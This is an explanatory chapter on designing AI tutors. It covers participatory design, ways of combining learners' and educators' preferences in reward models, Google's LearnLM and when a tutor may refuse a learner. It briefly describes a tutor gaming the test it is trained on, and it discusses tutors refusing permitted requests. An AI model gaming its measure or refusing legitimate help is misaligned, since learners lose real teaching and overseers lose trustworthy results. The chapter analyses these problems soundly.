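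If developers train a tutor to raise test scores, it may learn to exploit the test, just as it might exploit a benchmark. A tutor rewarded for marks on equations with one bracket might drill pupils on that form until they could solve it without understanding why the number outside the bracket multiplies the number inside. The mastery rule in Tennessee likewise improved results on its own measure without clearly improving learning.

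Developers can reduce the risk by choosing which outcome to measure before the trial begins, having someone else write the test, and including kinds of problems that the tutor has never practised with pupils. They also need to keep that test out of training. If they use it to choose between dozens of versions, they will gradually select for whatever scores well on it, and will need a new test.

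## What changes when learners and educators help design the tutor?

Learners in a trial can show that a tutor doesn't work, but by then someone else has decided what the tutor is for and what the trial measures. Participatory design includes the people who will use a system, or be affected by it, in those earlier decisions.

### From the factory to the classroom

Participatory design comes from Scandinavian workplaces. Kuhn and Winograd (1996), in *Participatory Design*, trace it to the early 1970s, when computer specialists began helping Norway's Iron and Metalworkers Union gain more influence over the computer systems employers were introducing. One of them, Kristen Nygaard, worked with the union towards a national agreement that gave unions a right to take part in decisions about designing and introducing new technology at work. Bødker, Ehn and colleagues, in *Co-operative Design*, describe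 a later project, Utopia, which the Nordic graphic workers' unions initiated in 1981. Ehn, in *Scandinavian Design*, writes that a strong commitment to industrial democracy lay behind this work. The unions wanted a say over systems that would change their members' jobs, which easier software alone would not have given them.

According to *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022), American companies took up participatory design in the 1970s and 1980s mainly to make better products in less time and at lower cost, and the work did not have to benefit the users who helped. A pupil who comments on an AI tutor today is usually closer to those users than to the Norwegian metalworkers. The pupil's comments may improve the product, but no agreement obliges anyone to act on them.

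### Arnstein's ladder

Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, ranked forms of participation by how much power they give people. She had advised the United States government on citizen participation, and she drew her examples from federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods. The right-hand column here applies her eight rungs to an imaginary school that is getting an AI tutor:

| Rung | What participants can do | At the school |
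|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Run the programme | Pupils and teachers run the project and hire the developer |
| 7. Delegated power | Hold most of the votes | They have a majority on the committee that approves each version |
| 6. Partnership | Negotiate and share decisions | The developer needs their agreement to change how the tutor gives hints |
| 5. Placation | Advise, while others decide | Two pupils sit on an advisory board |
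| 4. Consultation | Give opinions | Pupils fill in a survey about hints |
| 3. Informing | Receive information | A letter home announces the tutor |
| 2. Therapy | Submit to being "cured" | Pupils who complain about hints attend a session on patience |
| 1. Manipulation | Lend their names to a decision | Pupils pose for photographs with a tutor the school has already bought |

Arnstein called the bottom two rungs non-participation, the next three tokenism and the top three citizen power.

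One of Arnstein's examples shows how consultation can mislead even when the organisers listen. Surveys repeatedly found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds for their neighbourhoods. But most of the women didn't know their options, and had asked for something small because they thought they might get it. Arnstein thought they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was possible. Pupils who say they prefer short hints to long ones may likewise not know that a tutor could quietly alert their teacher when they are stuck.

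Consultation can also change a plan. In Denver, planners assumed that residents needed lessons in consumer skills because local shopkeepers overcharged them. Residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and were often the only people nearby who would cash a cheque. The planners and residents agreed to set up credit institutions instead.

Arnstein warned that her ladder was a simplification, since real programmes might need 150 rungs and neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc. The second point matters in schools, where a teacher has a lot of power over a pupil and very little over Google. A project that gives educators a real say may leave learners with no more say than before.

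### Four roles for children

Children are harder to involve than adults because they are at school all day, struggle to put abstract ideas into words and are used to adults being in charge. *The Role of Children in the Design of New Technology* (Druin, 1999) describes four roles for them. A user works with a finished product while adults observe. A tester tries a prototype before its release. An informant contributes at whatever stages the adults think useful, perhaps before there is anything to test. A design partner takes part throughout and has an equal stake in the result.

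Druin gives the example of a children's encyclopedia on CD-ROM. Its designer asked young children where they most liked to play after school, and they often said they liked to climb trees. The encyclopedia's main screen became a tree, with branches to click on instead of menus. These children were informants, and they changed the design a great deal, but the adults chose the question and decided which answers to use.

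In Druin's laboratory at the University of Maryland, children aged 7 to 11 worked with adult researchers twice a week as design partners. The children and adults had to learn to work together without a teacher in charge, so they began with exercises such as redesigning a milk carton. Druin acknowledges that her experience of working with children as partners colours her account. She also quotes two other researchers who found that many ideas from children were impossible to program or conflicted with what the software was supposed to teach.

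### How Google involved learners and educators

Google used several of these methods before it released its first LearnLM report in May 2024. Jurenka and colleagues held two workshops in the UK, one for 60 learners, mainly university students, and one for 34 educators, mainly high school science and maths teachers. In small groups, participants described their experience of education. They then imagined a learner in difficulty and discussed how AI and social conditions might help or make things worse.

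Learners and educators both valued personal tutoring, and both complained that tutors, human or AI, often didn't know the details of a particular syllabus or exam. Learners felt more comfortable asking an AI tutor to explain something again because they were less afraid of being judged. They knew that AI made mistakes and were mostly happy to work around them. Educators worried more about mistakes, cheating and "wall-of-text" replies that weren't adapted to the learner's level.

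The team then enrolled three adults who wanted to learn Python in an online course. During the first weeks, it interviewed them and held sessions in which a researcher played an AI tutor over text chat. This method, called Wizard of Oz, lets designers find out what people want from a machine before they build it. The three learners wanted short messages, small steps, frequent checks on what they knew, and a tutor that could see their course materials. They didn't want it to give too much away, because they took pride in doing things themselves.

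The researchers also interviewed six teachers and academics who specialised in AI and learning science. They used these interviews to derive principles for tutors, such as explaining step by step, noticing when a learner is struggling and not giving away solutions too early.

A separate Google project, ShiffBot, started with a single educator, Daniel Shiffman, a New York University professor who teaches programming in class and on YouTube. The team interviewed him and his students, watched his classes, and built a chatbot that ran inside the code editor he used for teaching. It referred students to the relevant parts of his videos and imitated his encouraging style. One student liked that it "doesn't disrupt the learning process". LearnLM-Tutor, the tutor in the May 2024 report, adopted ShiffBot's guiding principles but did not try to copy Shiffman's personality or way of teaching.

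### What became of two requests

The finished tutor wrote shorter messages, as participants in the design sessions had requested. Educators and some learners had complained about walls of text, and the three Python learners had asked for short messages. Google's rubric included managing the learner's cognitive load, partly by dividing information into manageable chunks, and the team chose to make LearnLM-Tutor reply more briefly. Its messages averaged 298 tokens (words or pieces of words), about 30% fewer than Gemini 1.0's 423.

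Participants had asked for shorter messages because long replies were hard to take in, but shortening them didn't clearly solve the problem. A shorter reply can still be hard to follow, and educators' scores for manageable chunks did not improve between the earlier versions of the tutor and the final one. Educators also rated LearnLM-Tutor as somewhat less encouraging than Gemini 1.0. That difference could be chance, but the researchers suspected that the shorter messages might be one cause.

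The request not to give too much away had wider support. The Python learners and the six specialists both made it, and it was also the first of ShiffBot's principles. Google wrote it into the educators' rubric and the instructions for an automatic judge, and trained early versions of the tutor to follow it. The team later reversed some of this training after complaints about needless questions.

The Python learners had chosen their course for its own sake, so what they asked for may differ from what students want under a deadline. They also said "too much" without specifying how many hints should come before an explanation, so Google's researchers had to decide that themselves. Learners could judge the result only by using the tutor, which is a good reason to bring the same people back after the first version.

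It is hard to tell how much difference the participants made. Google combined what they said with reviews of research, and many teaching experts would have advised that a tutor should not give solutions too early. The workshops may have confirmed a rule that the team would have adopted anyway.

### Where the project stands on the ladder

Most of Google's project was consultation, Arnstein's fourth rung. Google chose the participants, set the exercises and decided which principles to prioritise. The teachers who helped turn the principles into a rubric were closer to the fifth rung, since they advised on a document that Google controlled. Shiffman came nearest to partnership, because his materials, software and teaching style shaped the whole of ShiffBot, but this gave no power to the learners and educators who would later use LearnLM-Tutor. In Druin's terms, the Python learners were informants.

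Consultation still influenced more of the technology in Google's project than it usually does. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) examined 80 AI projects that described themselves as participatory. All 80 let people influence the user interface, such as how the system explained its outputs, but only eight let them influence the model, for instance its objective. Google used its participants' principles to write training data and to judge the tutor's replies, so the principles could affect how it taught. However, Google could drop any request, and it later partly dropped one.

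### When pupils and teachers answer each other

Google held separate workshops for learners and educators, so neither group had to respond to the other. *Designing for Complementarity*, by Holstein, McLaren and Aleven, used a method that made teachers and students respond to each other. The study predates ChatGPT and concerned classrooms where students worked with AI tutoring software while a teacher walked round and helped. Ten teachers and 14 students from American middle schools took part in individual sessions.

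The researchers drew storyboards, short comic strips that each showed a possible feature. Participants reacted to each idea and rated it positive, neutral or negative. They then read what the other group had said about it. They could also write their own storyboard, which the next participant would see. The collection grew from 11 ideas to 24.

The longest exchange was about privacy:

| Idea | Teachers | Students |
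|---|---|---|
| Alert the teacher when a student is frustrated, misbehaving or doing very well | Among their favourites | Upset by parts of it; one called alerts about emotions "really creepy" |
| Let students hide all their data from the teacher (a student's idea) | Their least favourite | Third least popular |
| Tell students when the software has alerted the teacher (a teacher's idea) | Meant to make the system more open | Among their least favourite |
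| Ask the student's permission before sharing certain data (a student's idea) | Generally agreed where emotions were concerned | Their favourite |

Participants could propose alternatives as well as rate the first idea, and this led to a version that both groups could largely accept. Ratings alone would have shown a gap between learners and educators, which the researchers might have settled by counting votes. Students did not want complete privacy, since many thought a teacher should know when someone was really struggling. They also disliked being told about alerts they could not stop, which a designer who assumed that openness is always welcome would not have guessed.

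Students and teachers also disagreed about when the tutoring software should alert the teacher that a student was stuck. Students liked a system that would first suggest asking for help, then alert the teacher only if they ignored the suggestion and stayed stuck for several minutes. Some teachers wanted to know immediately. People on both sides suggested a compromise in which the software would alert the teacher as soon as it had recommended asking for help and the student had done something else.

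Teachers and students agreed on some points from the start. They liked an "invisible hand raise" that would let a student ask for help without classmates noticing, and they disliked automatic encouraging messages to frustrated students. One teacher thought the software was trying to do the teacher's job, and a student said, "No emotional responses, please." Google's Python learners, by contrast, wanted an encouraging tutor. They were adults studying online, with no teacher in the room to encourage them, so a developer can't safely assume that one group wants what the other does.

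Participants' influence was limited here too, because nobody had promised to build what they agreed on. There is some evidence that a tool of this kind can help students learn. Holstein and Aleven (2021), in *Designing for human–AI complementarity in K-12 education*, describe Lumilo, smart glasses that show teachers in real time which students may need help. In a classroom experiment, students using tutoring software learned more when their teacher had the glasses than when the teacher did not. This comparison doesn't show whether participation in the design itself improves learning. Testing that would require comparing a tool that teachers helped design with one that specialists designed alone.

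### Letting pupils try the AI first

In *Designing AI Peers for Collaborative Mathematical Problem Solving with Middle School Students* (2026), pupils solve maths problems in groups, with and without an AI system that acts as another member of the group, and then design how such a classmate should behave. An earlier project had asked pupils about an AI maths partner's appearance and whether they would trust it. Asking about its behaviour lets pupils influence how the group works. Having worked with an AI classmate also makes them less likely to make requests without knowing what else is possible, as the mothers who asked for playgrounds did.

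Adults need similar preparation. *Configuring AI for Exploratory Learning* (2026), a study with educators, argues that participants need help reasoning about AI as well as a chance to react to what researchers show them. The researchers recorded when each idea came up in a session to separate the concerns educators arrived with from their responses to the researchers' example. A similar record would have made Google's workshops easier to interpret.

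### Consultation without power

*Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) warns of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses people's involvement to make its plans look legitimate. The 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues studied give some grounds for this concern. Only eight involved people in shaping the system's scope and purpose, and none let them decide against using AI. Sixty-eight asked people for their preferences or values, through methods such as interviews and role-play, but 57 of those did so only once.

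Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who had worked on such projects, and many wished they had done more. They described short deadlines, limited money and managers with other priorities. One argued that two hours of participation was better than none, and said that full participation would mean people coming to the office to make every decision, which would leave them no life of their own.

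Delgado and colleagues argue that a little participation can be worse than none if it uses people's time for someone else's benefit or replaces something more meaningful. They recommend deciding at the outset which choices people can influence and how much authority they will have, though they don't insist that participants control every project. For example, a developer could let pupils and teachers decide together what the tutor reports to the teacher, and tell them that specialists will decide whether its maths is correct, so that they know whether the session is worth their time.

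### Who takes part, and who gets paid

Projects tend not to invite the people with the most to lose. Birhane and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google or DeepMind, point out that those left out typically include people with low literacy, little free time or few connections. In 74 of the 80 projects Delgado and colleagues studied, the project's leaders chose the participants. Some recruited whoever was easy to reach, and one educational project had educators play the part of children. Jurenka and colleagues say that practical considerations determined whom they invited, and that learners in the UK probably have easier access to AI tools than learners in many other countries.

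A small, unusual group can still help a developer find problems with a tutor. If one pupil says the tutor's praise sounds sarcastic, the developer can fix it without knowing how many others noticed. But to learn what most pupils want, the developer needs a larger sample that includes pupils who gave up on the tutor and would never volunteer for a workshop.

People also contribute to a tutor's design without attending a workshop. Sloane and colleagues argue that everyone whose clicks and corrections improve an AI system is doing work for its owner, often without knowing it. They recommend asking for consent, allowing people to opt out and offering to pay those who take part. Paying workshop participants is straightforward, but consent is harder when a school sets homework on the tutor, because pupils can't easily refuse. Schools could at least let pupils use the tutor without giving the developer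 their conversations for training.

A group that controls its own data has more power than one that is only asked for its opinion. Birhane and colleagues describe how Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days in 2018, enough to build tools such as speech recognition. They refused to share the recordings with companies because they didn't want outsiders to shape the future of the language. Similarly, teachers and pupils who own a large collection of tutoring conversations could set conditions on its use, though a single school probably has too little data to bargain with.

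### Replacing participants with language models

Some researchers and companies propose to avoid these problems by having a language model answer as a participant would. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 16 such proposals, including three commercial products. The intended benefits were greater speed or scale (14 proposals), lower costs (eight), representation of a wider range of people (eight) and protection of participants from harm (six). The last reason carries some weight in education, where it is hard to justify trying out a poor tutor on children.

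Agnew and colleagues found that the models of the time invented facts, reflected attitudes from when they were trained and represented minority opinions poorly. They accept that better models may overcome these faults. Their main objection is about power, and it would apply even if a model imitated people perfectly. A person can withhold data, complain, walk out or report a developer to a regulator, but the developer makes all those decisions when participants are simulated.

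Google trained LearnLM-Tutor partly on conversations in which a language model played the learner, and two of Agnew's co-authors, Kevin McKee and Shakir Mohamed, also worked on that tutor. Using simulated learners is compatible with Agnew's position as long as they add to what real learners contribute. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) similarly concludes that models can complement human participants but not replace them. A developer could reasonably use a simulated pupil to check that a tutor still works after a hundred wrong answers before any child uses it, then ask real pupils whether they want it.

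Even a model trained on people's own choices can soon misrepresent them. Delgado and colleagues interviewed a researcher who had asked people to choose between ways of sharing out a resource, to train a model to vote on their behalf. Some at first favoured whatever was closest to where they lived, but as they compared more cases, they started to wonder whether poverty and income should count too. By the end, many had quite different priorities, so a model trained on their first answers would have kept voting for views they no longer held.

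## How can conflicting judgments be combined?

A developer who consults both learners and educators may find that the two groups favour different tutors. In an appendix to Google's first LearnLM report, Jurenka and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether to collect preferences for training from learners, educators or both, and how to combine the answers from both. They expected raters to disagree about teaching even more than they usually do, because good teaching is hard to define and several replies to the same pupil may be equally good. They thought reward models and reinforcement learning were the most promising way to build a good tutor, but they trained that version only on example dialogues.

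A developer who trains one tutor on both groups' choices will combine them somehow, even without deciding how.

### What pooling does

Usually the developer pools everyone's choices and trains a reward model on them. The model receives the question and the replies, but not who chose between them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information "hidden context". They proved that when evaluators differ in ways the data don't record, ordinary training ranks replies by a voting rule called the Borda count. In a Borda election with three candidates, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last.

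The proof starts from the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference in rewards into a chance of winning. When the model fits the data as well as it can, every reply y satisfies

sum over all replies z of σ(R(y) − R(z)) = sum over all replies z of P(y beats z)

where a reply counts as beating itself half the time. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for y, and the right side is the number y really gets. The left side goes up whenever R(y) goes up, so a reply with more real wins must have a higher reward. Adding up a reply's chances of beating each of the others gives the same number as its average Borda points.

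The result assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of replies is compared equally often, and that the reward model can give any reply any score. Real training meets none of these conditions, so the Borda count only approximates what a developer will get.

### Three replies to one pupil

Suppose a pupil asks for help with 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5. The tutor could give the full solution (S), a worked example of a similar equation (W) or a hint (H). Suppose also that 60% of the evaluators are learners, who all rank the replies S, W, H, and 40% are educators, who all rank them H, W, S.

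| Reply | Points from learners | Points from educators | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 | 0.4 × 0 = 0 | 1.2 |
| Worked example | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Hint | 0.6 × 0 = 0 | 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 | 0.8 |

The full solution gets the highest fitted reward, about 0.27 above the worked example's, which is about 0.27 above the hint's. Training then exaggerates this lead. If the tutor starts out giving each reply equally often, and the developer uses the same penalty as in the earlier hint-or-solution example (β = 0.2), the trained tutor gives the full solution 76% of the time, the worked example 19% and the hint 5%.

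Other rules give other winners, although nobody's opinion changes:

| Rule | Winner |
|---|---|
| Borda count, 60% learners | Full solution |
| Borda count, 60% educators | Hint |
| Borda count, each group counting for half | Three-way tie |
| Pick the reply with the highest score from whichever group likes it less | Worked example |
| Educators rule out their last choice, then learners decide | Worked example |
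| Learners rule out their last choice, then educators decide | Worked example |

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) varied who gave the feedback used to train language models and how the training handled disagreement, and found that both changed how the resulting models behaved.

Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers should use social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, to decide whose feedback to collect and how to combine it. The theory shows what can go wrong with each rule for combining feedback, but it can't supply a perfect one. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, no method of turning people's rankings into a group ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions.

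### How the Borda count can mislead

In their survey of this research, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that the Borda count tends to favour replies that most people find acceptable over replies that a narrow majority loves. In the example above the compromise doesn't win, but it would if three-quarters of the educators moved the worked example from second place to first. It would then score 1.3, the full solution 1.2 and the hint 0.5, even though 60% of evaluators would still prefer the full solution to either alternative.

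The developer might still end up with the full solution, because many developers replace the split vote on each pair of replies with the majority's choice before training. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the voting rule to one that counts how many head-to-head comparisons each reply wins, and the full solution wins both of its comparisons.

The educators who moved the worked example to first place might not actually prefer it. An educator who prefers the hint, but expects the full solution to win, gets a better result by ranking the worked example first. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that the Borda count rewards this kind of misreporting. A paid rater who sees isolated pairs of replies seldom knows enough to misreport strategically, but an organisation that supplies thousands of ratings might.

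Near-copies cause another problem. A language model usually writes the replies that people compare, and it may write the same reply several times in slightly different words. Suppose it writes three versions of the worked example, and people are evenly split between them. With the revised opinions, each version now scores 2.3 and the full solution scores 2.4, so the full solution wins because the worked example appeared in three versions. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that adding an exact copy of a reply should leave the learned rewards unchanged, at least when the data accurately reflect people's preferences.

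Comparisons also don't show how strongly people prefer one reply to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American high school students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for students from low-income families. Training on users' choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which saves most users a little time but may deprive a few of the chance to go to college. The researchers proved that no method can always determine the average benefit of each reply from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. A tutoring company would need to ask learners how much a reply helped, or measure it. But if the company gave more weight to strong preferences, the people with the most extreme ones could determine how the tutor teaches everyone else.

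Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each reply, with a wide range indicating disagreement. They tested it on chatbot data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Scoring replies by the low end of the predicted range reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. A tutoring company could use a similar model to detect that people disagree about full solutions. But if the company records whether each evaluator is a learner or an educator, it can also see who disagrees with whom.

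### Choosing the weights

Once the developer has recorded evaluators' roles, it can choose a weight for each group so that hiring more learners no longer gives learners more influence, but it still has to justify the weights. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) describes an earlier system that weighted models of different communities by their share of the population. In a class of 30 pupils and one teacher, that would give the pupils 97% of the weight. Equal weights produce a tie in the three-reply example, though they sound fairer.

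The stated weights may also differ from how much each group actually influences the result. *PEARL* (2026), a paper on training Socratic tutors, warns that when developers average several objectives, those whose scores vary most can dominate. If learners use the whole of a ten-point scale and educators rate everything between six and eight, a 50–50 average mostly follows the learners' ratings.

There seems to be no published AI tutor trained on both learners' and educators' own preferences. The nearest examples combine an estimate of the student's success with an estimate of teaching quality, and language models supply both. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, scored each possible reply as

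λ × (chance that the student's next answer is correct) + (1 − λ) × (rubric score)

A model of student behaviour predicted the first number, and OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied the second. The researchers then trained a small tutor to prefer replies with higher totals, usually with λ = 0.5.

In one problem, Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 a half-dozen. A student has confused her income with her profit. GPT-4o, acting as the tutor, worked out the profit on a half-dozen and asked the student to recalculate the total. The student model predicted a 59% chance of a correct answer after this reply. The trained tutor asked the student only to divide 50 by 2, and the predicted chance was 84%. Both replies got full marks on the rubric, so averaging the rubric score with the predicted chance gives totals of 0.795 for GPT-4o and 0.92 for the trained tutor.

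Across the test dialogues, the trained tutor's replies had an average 65% chance of leading to a correct answer, compared with 49% for GPT-4o's, and the two had almost the same rubric score. Increasing λ generally raised the predicted success rate and lowered the rubric score. But the tutor succeeded mainly by setting smaller tasks, so a student might answer correctly by halving 50 without understanding profit. No real students used the tutor. Two university students ranked replies by how likely they were to lead to a correct answer, and their rankings were almost unrelated.

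Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, scored whole conversations with a simulated student. Each score was the share of attempts in which the student solved the problem afterwards, minus a penalty λ if any automatic judge rejected the teaching. Suppose the student solves the problem 80% of the time after a rejected conversation and 40% of the time after an accepted one. With λ = 0.25, the rejected conversation scores higher (0.55 against 0.40), but with λ = 0.5 it scores lower (0.30 against 0.40). A stricter version gave every rejected conversation the same bad score, however well the student did.

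| Penalty | Rise in the student's solve rate (percentage points) | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| Stricter version | 12.6 | 5.3% |

A moderate penalty prevented most of the giveaways and only slightly reduced the number of problems solved. The stricter version prevented hardly any more giveaways than the largest penalty did, but it did much better on problems solved (20.5 points) when the tutor planned its replies first. Since the student was a language model answering the same problem again, the solve rate may be a poor measure of what a child would remember.

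Neither project weighed what learners want against what educators want. A pupil who asks for the solution at bedtime is asking for something other than a tutor that maximises the chance of a correct next answer. Objectives like these can also leave out things that learners value. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) reports that training a tutor on the learning gains of a simulated student gave it no incentive to offer encouragement or build rapport. Google's three Python learners had asked for an encouraging tutor.

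### Keeping the groups' scores separate

A developer can also train one reward model on learners' choices and another on educators'. *LEMUR* (2026) tested separate reward models in a simulated control task with two conflicting sources of feedback. Even when one source put 90% of its weight on the first goal and the other put 90% on the second, the method achieved more than 90% of what was possible with full knowledge of each source's preferences. The task was unrelated to education, and the sources were simulated, with perfectly clear goals.

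For the homework question, separate models would show that the full solution scores 2 with learners and 0 with educators, that the hint scores the reverse, and that the worked example scores 1 with both. The developer could then see that the worked example is a compromise, which isn't visible from the pooled scores of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8. Coyne and colleagues likewise concluded from their study of essay feedback that such systems need more than one measure.

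The developer still has to choose a reply. One option is to take the lower of the two groups' ratings for each reply and choose the reply for which that rating is highest. This protects both groups, but it assumes that a rating of 1 means the same to learners and educators. The result also depends on how the developer divides people into groups. If pupils who are completely stuck are counted separately from other learners and can't follow the worked example, that reply may no longer be chosen.

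*EduAlign* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) balances several scores less abruptly. Its reward model rates helpfulness, personalisation and creativity separately. Training gives extra credit for improving whichever quality is furthest from full marks, and less credit to a reply that raises one quality while lowering another. Education experts gave the resulting models the highest average ratings for all three qualities. A developer could try the same method with learners' and educators' scores. In this study, school pupils supplied the test questions, but the raters were researchers and doctoral students.

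### Giving each group different questions

Some disagreements disappear if each group judges only what it is well placed to judge. Educators can check the algebra in a tutor's reply, and learners can say whether the reply addressed their confusion. The developer then doesn't have to average an educator's low rating for a mathematical error with a learner's high rating for the same reply.

*ClinTutor-R1* (2025), a paper on a tutor for groups of medical students, shows why some criteria should not be traded off against others. When the researchers rewarded friendliness, the tutor sometimes softened or avoided corrections of students' dangerous medical ideas. When they rewarded reaching the right diagnosis, it gave the diagnosis away. They therefore scored progress and teaching separately and added a safety veto that friendliness could not outweigh.

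This division works less well for the amount of help, which neither group is clearly better qualified to judge. A veto doesn't avoid the problem, because the result depends on how many replies it can rule out. If educators can reject one of the three replies, the worked example wins, but if they can reject two, only the hint is left and they have made the choice themselves. No voting rule can settle whether either group is entitled to a veto, because that is a moral question.

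In 2022, Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed another approach, "jury learning", for tasks such as identifying toxic comments. The developer trains a model to predict how each evaluator would judge something, then decides what mix of people should sit on a jury. The model predicts the verdicts of jurors who fit that mix. A tutoring company could choose a jury of mostly educators for a primary school product and mostly learners for an adult revision app, without collecting new ratings for each.

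Choosing how many learners and educators sit on the jury still weights their judgments, but the weighting is visible. A jury of seven learners and five educators would choose the full solution over the hint, and reversing those numbers would reverse the choice. Predicting jurors' judgments also requires enough data about each person. Students in the Michigan programming course gave about four ratings each, so a model would have to predict most of their opinions from other people's.

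### Building a tutor that can teach in different ways

All these methods produce one way of teaching for everyone. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues described three alternatives in 2024. A model could give the whole range of reasonable answers, reproduce the spread of opinion in a population, or let someone steer it towards a particular set of values. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) presents these alternatives as part of a move towards letting different people set their own targets for an AI system.

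The first two don't suit homework very well. If a tutor shows the hint, the worked example and the full solution together, it gives away the solution. A tutor that matches the proportions of first choices in the example would randomly give 60% of pupils the full solution and 40% the hint. It would never give the worked example, even though nobody ranked it last.

Steering is more promising. In *PIVOT*, Fawzi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built sliders that let a teacher increase or reduce six kinds of tutoring, including hints, direct explanations and reflective questions. The sliders adjust the model's internal activity as it writes, without retraining it or rewording its instructions. Thirty teachers used them to shape conversations with a simulated student, and 22 preferred their version to one with the sliders off. Teachers can therefore get a tutor more to their taste. But they could keep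 adjusting the conversation until they were satisfied, which made a favourable verdict likely, and no learner judged the results.

Students could have sliders too. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* recommends letting students see and change the teaching style a system has chosen for them. If both students and teachers have sliders, the developer needs to decide whose setting takes priority.

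### Google's answer: follow the instructions

By December 2024, Google had stopped trying to settle on one definition of good teaching. After its first report, schools, education companies, non-profits and government agencies contacted the LearnLM team, which held more than 20 follow-up interviews. The team concluded in *LearnLM* that ideal tutoring was too hard to define across so many ages, subjects, cultures and philosophies, and that what suits one setting may be wrong in another. It therefore thought it best to let the teacher or developer specify how the tutor should behave, an approach it called "pedagogical instruction following".

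The model first trains on example conversations, each beginning with system instructions that describe the teaching that follows. These instructions have to be specific, because the model learns to ignore vague ones that don't help it predict the tutor's words. Reinforcement learning then rewards replies for following the instructions, based on raters' judgments. The team mixed all this material into Gemini's general training. Gemini learns to connect a behaviour with the instructions that asked for it, so a Socratic dialogue doesn't teach it to withhold answers from everyone.

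This removes some of the hidden context. A rater who favours hints and one who favours worked examples would choose different replies if asked which taught better. If the instructions are to "show a similar worked example, but don't solve the pupil's equation", both can agree that the full solution fails and the worked example passes. The reward model also receives the instructions, so it can learn to reward the hint in one classroom and the worked example in another.

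Raters will still disagree about instructions that need interpretation. For example, "Use a motivating tone" doesn't specify whether to praise a wrong attempt. In such cases, Google again has to pool raters' opinions. When nobody has written teaching instructions, as when an adult opens a general chatbot to learn statistics, the company's default applies.

The approach also moves the original disagreement to whoever writes the instructions. The organisations that advised Google write such instructions, so it is natural that their most common request was for a tutor that would obey its instructions even if a student tried to get round them.

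The trial with Eedi in British schools shows how much one author can decide. The instructions, printed in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, told LearnLM to teach in a "clipped, Socratic style" and gave further directions based on the pupil's year group and predicted quiz score. They also told it not to reveal that it was a bot, presumably so that pupils would treat it like the human tutors in the trial. Pupils could not change these instructions, though the supervising tutors could edit a message when the questions became too much.

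## When may a tutor refuse what a learner asks for, and who decides?

A trial can show that hints teach more than solutions, but it can't show that anyone has the right to refuse a learner who asks for a solution.

Paternalism means overriding someone's choice, without their consent, for what you believe is their own good. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argued in 2000 for a broader definition, in which an act is paternalistic if it puts your judgment in place of someone else's on a matter that is properly theirs to decide. Refusing help can do that, even though a pupil whose tutor won't solve an equation is still free to solve it or ask a friend. Whether a refusal is paternalistic therefore depends on the reason for it. If a company's tutor won't write an essay because the student would learn more by writing it, the refusal is paternalistic, whereas a refusal because the essay counts towards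 a grade protects other students.

Soft paternalism permits intervention only when a choice is uninformed or not really voluntary. Hard paternalism also permits overriding even a well-informed adult. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagined someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn them, a passer-by may pull them back, because the person doesn't want to fall in the river. Mill thought that someone who knows the danger should decide for themselves whether to risk it.

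Students often take a solution because they wrongly expect to learn from it, and in this they resemble the person at the bridge. But a tutor always has time to warn them, in one sentence, what they will miss by skipping the step, and can then give the answer. When the student is an adult, this mistake justifies a warning more easily than a refusal.

### Three requests

A 13-year-old wants the homework answers. Mill excluded children from his harm principle, and most people agree that adults may sometimes overrule them. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a "right to an open future", which requires adults to protect choices the child can only make later. A pupil who never learns algebra, for example, can't decide at 18 to become an engineer. But giving a pupil one answer doesn't close off any such choice, so this argument supports a tutor that usually withholds answers,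 but not always. In *Pupils using AI to do coursework are cheating themselves*, Whittaker (2026) warns of a similar loss, in which pupils get a grade in the short term but are left with a longer-term gap in their learning.

A university student might ask a tutor to write their work the night before a deadline. If the work is assessed, the tutor can refuse in order to protect everyone whose degree depends on honest marks. If it is an optional revision exercise, only the student stands to lose, and an adult may reasonably decide that sleep matters more than the practice. The university can still provide a tutor that only gives hints, just as it can provide a maths tutor that doesn't help with history, as long as students know about the limit and can easily get other help.

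If an adult wants a script to rename 400 photographs and has no wish to learn programming, a tutor should supply the script rather than ask them what a loop might do. It should also warn them if running the script could delete any files. The answer might change if they had said last week that they were training to be a programmer.

### Why defer to the learner?

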